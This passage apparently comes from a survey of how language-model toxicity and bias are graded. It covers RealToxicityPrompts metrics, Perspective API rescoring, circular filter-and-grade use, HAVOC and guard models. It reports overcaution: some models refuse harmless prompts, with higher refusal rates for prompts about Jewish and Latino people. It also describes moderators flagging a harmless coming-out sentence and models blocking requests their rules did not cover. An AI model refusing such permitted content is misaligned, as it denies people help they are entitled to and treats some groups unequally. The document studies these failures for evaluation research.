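Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safer. A grader that counts only harmful answers would miss the problems that refusals cause.

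Refusal rates for harmless prompts differ depending on which group the prompt is about. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because some ToxiGen sentences may be wrongly labelled harmless. But the older Llama 3 8B was clearly wrong to refuse a prompt whose writer said they were proud to be Jewish, which it declined to answer in case its response seemed discriminatory.

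Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. The clearest case is Airavata, an Indian model, which gave harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.2% of all harmful ToxiGen prompts. DeepSeek-R1 7B, however, did worst on prompts about Jewish people.

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that larger models protect groups less evenly. As Qwen models grew from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of attacks they resisted rose from 2% to 16%. The largest model resisted 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% for physical disabilities. The smallest model's rates were all close to 2%, so resistance must have risen for the disability groups too, but by far less than for Black people.

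Some general language models used as moderators still repeat the mistake Jigsaw's early classifier made with "I am a gay man". In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents, while Gemma 2 9B correctly passed it. This single example isn't enough to establish an error rate.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the research on grading follows a test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, designed to find out how easily a language model slips into toxic text. It works as follows:

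1. The researchers scored sentences from OpenWebText with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so that toxic sentences were as common as harmless ones.
2. They cut each sentence in half. The first half became a prompt, and they scored both halves separately. Of about 99,000 prompts, 21,744 counted as toxic.
3. A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time.
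4. Perspective scores every continuation.

The test produces two main figures. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these over all prompts:

EMT = (1 / N) · Σₚ maxᵢ t(cₚᵢ)

Here N is the number of prompts, cₚᵢ is the i-th continuation of prompt p, and t is the continuation's Perspective score. Suppose there are two prompts, and their highest scores are 0.85 and 0.35. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.60 and the toxicity probability is 50%, even if only one of the 50 continuations is toxic.

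GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% on harmless prompts. These figures describe a model's worst output, which matters if a single toxic answer can do serious damage, but they magnify Perspective's false positives. If Perspective wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations, a model that never writes anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, over 25 continuations. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2.

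The number of continuations per prompt also has a large effect on toxicity probability. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, had a toxicity probability of 17% on harmless prompts, compared with 23% for further training on non-toxic text. But PPLM was so slow that they generated only ten continuations per prompt with it, instead of 25. With 25, its figure could have been as high as 1 − 0.83²·⁵, or 37%, if every prompt carried the same risk. It would be lower if a few prompts caused most of the toxic output, so it is unclear which method reduced toxicity more.

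Later tests kept the design. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) extends it to other languages. It also uses Perspective as the grader but takes ten continuations per prompt, so its results aren't comparable with the original ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still reports both figures. When given toxic prompts, Bloom 7B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B had toxicity probabilities of 96%, 98% and 99.5%, which are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models well.

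### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to harmless, and 232 had changed the other way. The paper gives the net fall as 49%, although its counts imply 46%. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

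The change also affected HELM, a benchmark that compared 37 language models. Its toxicity test used 1,000 of the prompts and five continuations per prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations, 24 models changed rank on the share of toxic continuations. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (1st is the least toxic), although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places while its share stayed at 10.1%. Models in the lower half of the ranking were so close together that small score changes reordered them, while those at the top barely moved. HELM could therefore still separate the least toxic models from the rest, but a difference of a few places meant little.

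The rescoring doesn't show which version was more accurate. Earlier retraining had reduced Perspective's false positives for words like "gay", so part of the fall in scores may be a correction. But comparing scores from different versions can be misleading. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when the same outputs were rescored. A team that scored a new method at 0.25 in 2023 and compared it with UDDIA's published 0.332 would have reported a large improvement, although its method was slightly worse.

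### One tool as filter and grader

Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed the use of Perspective in 2026, argue that the field made a deeper mistake by using it at several stages. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, filter collections, and then grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that this grading confirms Perspective's errors instead of exposing them, since a model that inherits the errors can score well when the grader makes the same ones.

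Hartmann and colleagues' survey of 241 papers can't show how often Perspective is used both to filter a model's training data and to grade its outputs, because each paper has only one label. The survey also doesn't follow any model through this loop, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't quantified the effect. Their archive of Perspective's scores would help researchers study thresholds, but measuring the loop's effect would require training models with different filters and having people judge their answers.

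An invented example can at least show whether the argument works. Suppose a tool flags 90% of rude attacks, 20% of politely worded prejudice, 10% of harmless answers about gay people and 1% of other harmless answers. Model A is trained on unfiltered data. Model B is trained on data filtered with this tool, which removes much of the rude text but also many harmless texts about gay people. Model C is trained on data filtered by careful human readers. Each model produces 1,000 answers.

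| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude attacks | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Polite prejudice | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless answers about gay people | 100 | 50 | 130 |
| Other harmless answers | 820 | 900 | 840 |
| Actually harmful | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Harmful according to the same tool | 6.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful according to a different grader | 8.2% | 5.9% | 4.3% |

The tool ranks B ahead of C, although B gives more harmful answers. It misses most of B's polite prejudice and penalises C because it mentions gay people more often. It also exaggerates B's improvement over A, reporting that harmful answers fell by half when they fell by three-eighths. The other grader, which catches 80% of both kinds of harm and wrongly flags 2% of all harmless answers, gets the order right.

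If the tool caught 40% of polite prejudice instead of 20%, C would come out slightly ahead of B. The wrong ranking comes from shared errors, so a second classifier trained on similar labels could produce it too. Changing the grader helps only if the new one makes different mistakes.

The best real evidence, from Welbl and colleagues, is mixed. Human raters and Perspective both found the filtered models less toxic. But many of the high Perspective scores that remained were false positives, which made the models look more toxic than they were. Using the same tool to filter and grade can therefore distort a grade in either direction, and nobody has measured which effect is usually larger.

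### HAVOC

Mendu and colleagues built a test called HAVOC to cover harms that Perspective doesn't score, such as health disinformation. They took 10,376 passages from web pages and cut each one at the point most likely to lead a model into harmful text. Six models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters then continued the passages for up to 200 tokens. None of the models had the safety training that chatbots get. GPT-4 Omni, following the researchers' instructions, classified an average of 26.7% of the results as harmful.

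That figure combines toxic and safe prompts. The models produced harmful results for 76% of the toxic prompts but only 10% of the safe ones. These rates imply that about a quarter of the prompts were toxic and accounted for roughly two-thirds of all harmful results. The grader also read each prompt and continuation together, so the 76% partly measures the toxicity of the prompts themselves. If a prompt recommends a dangerous diet and the model adds a harmless sentence about breakfast, the combined text may still count as toxic.

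The grader also misses harm. On the expert-labelled pages, its recall was 61% for hate and violence and 57% for ideological harm, compared with 79% overall. Mendu and colleagues describe these two harms as less of a problem in the models' output than the others, but that may be partly because the grader is worst at detecting them.

GPT-4 Omni had also labelled the web pages the prompts came from. If it labels a certain kind of polite prejudice as safe, few passages chosen as toxic will contain it, and the grader will also miss it in the models' answers. HAVOC's grader is better on long texts than the one RealToxicityPrompts uses, but HAVOC has the same circularity.

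### What replaces Perspective

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Jigsaw's Perspective API, runs on a researcher's own computer. Its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. The developers warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

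OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective. In their 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the other three. Besides missing implicit hatred, all five too often flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and harmless texts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. The audit tested an OpenAI model from August 2023, so its results may not apply to the current one.

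Guard models are the newest option, but most developers train them to detect unsafe requests and answers rather than social bias in particular. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 46,781 texts from twelve datasets and tested Llama Guard 3 alongside other models. Llama Guard missed 44% of the biased texts and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. It did well on ToxiGen, with an F1 of 0.84, but found almost none of the stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Its miss rate was 51 percentage points higher for the demographic characteristic it handled worst than for the one it handled best.

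A much smaller classifier, DeBERTa, missed 5% of the biased texts after training on part of the collection, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Its gap in miss rates between characteristics was about 20 points. The comparison favours DeBERTa because the test texts came from the same datasets as its training texts. It also did worse on texts that attacked people for both gender and sexual orientation than on texts that attacked them for just one of these. Unusually, the study treats age as a separate target. In its tests, models were worst at detecting bias about nationality and physical appearance, not age, but the age examples came from only a few datasets.

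Guard models may also rely on particular words. Stranisci and colleagues measured how closely three of them matched the C4 word list, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two scored about 0.50, and Llama Guard scored 0.25. Some agreement is expected because listed words often appear in sexual text, but a guard model that accounted for context perfectly would still classify a page on sexual health differently from the list.

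### Fixed versions, a stated construct and independence

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, three of which address the problems in grading most directly.

Researchers first need a fixed version of a classifier that they can cite and run again. OpenAI's service uses a single name for its latest model, and the model behind that name can change, as happened with Perspective. Downloadable classifiers avoid this problem, but anyone who grades with a guard model also has to publish the prompt and the threshold. For services that change, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of texts, scoring it whenever a new language model joins the benchmark, and rescoring every language model's outputs if the results have shifted. The archive of Perspective's scores can't be used to grade new language models after the shutdown, because it contains no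 scores for their outputs.

A successor should also come with a written definition of the construct it measures, including where that construct stops applying. Otherwise a researcher may report a guard model's "unsafe" verdicts as toxicity. Stranisci and colleagues report that, among sentences no training data filter had flagged, 35% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property and 34% privacy. A written definition isn't enough, since a model may not follow it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models narrow rules and found that some blocked requests merely for mentioning harmful procedures, although the rules didn't cover such mentions.

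Hartmann and colleagues say that no available classifier meets both requirements. For downloadable guard models, this criticism applies as much to how people use them as to the models themselves, because a research group could use a fixed version, publish the policy and test whether the model follows it.

An independent grader is separate from the models it grades and from the company that sells them. Al Hasan and Biswas's results show why this matters. A Llama judge labelled Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful for 0.11% of toxic ToxiGen prompts, while a Qwen judge did so for 1.12%, ten times as many. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about refusals, so they differed on what counts as harmful. The Llama judge may have been lenient towards a related model, or the Qwen judge may have been stricter in general.

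The paper's human check is inconclusive. One of its authors reviewed 50 cases on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. If a machine has to do most of the grading, Yue and Vance's method of correcting totals with a random sample of human labels could help, provided that people label a separate sample for each model.
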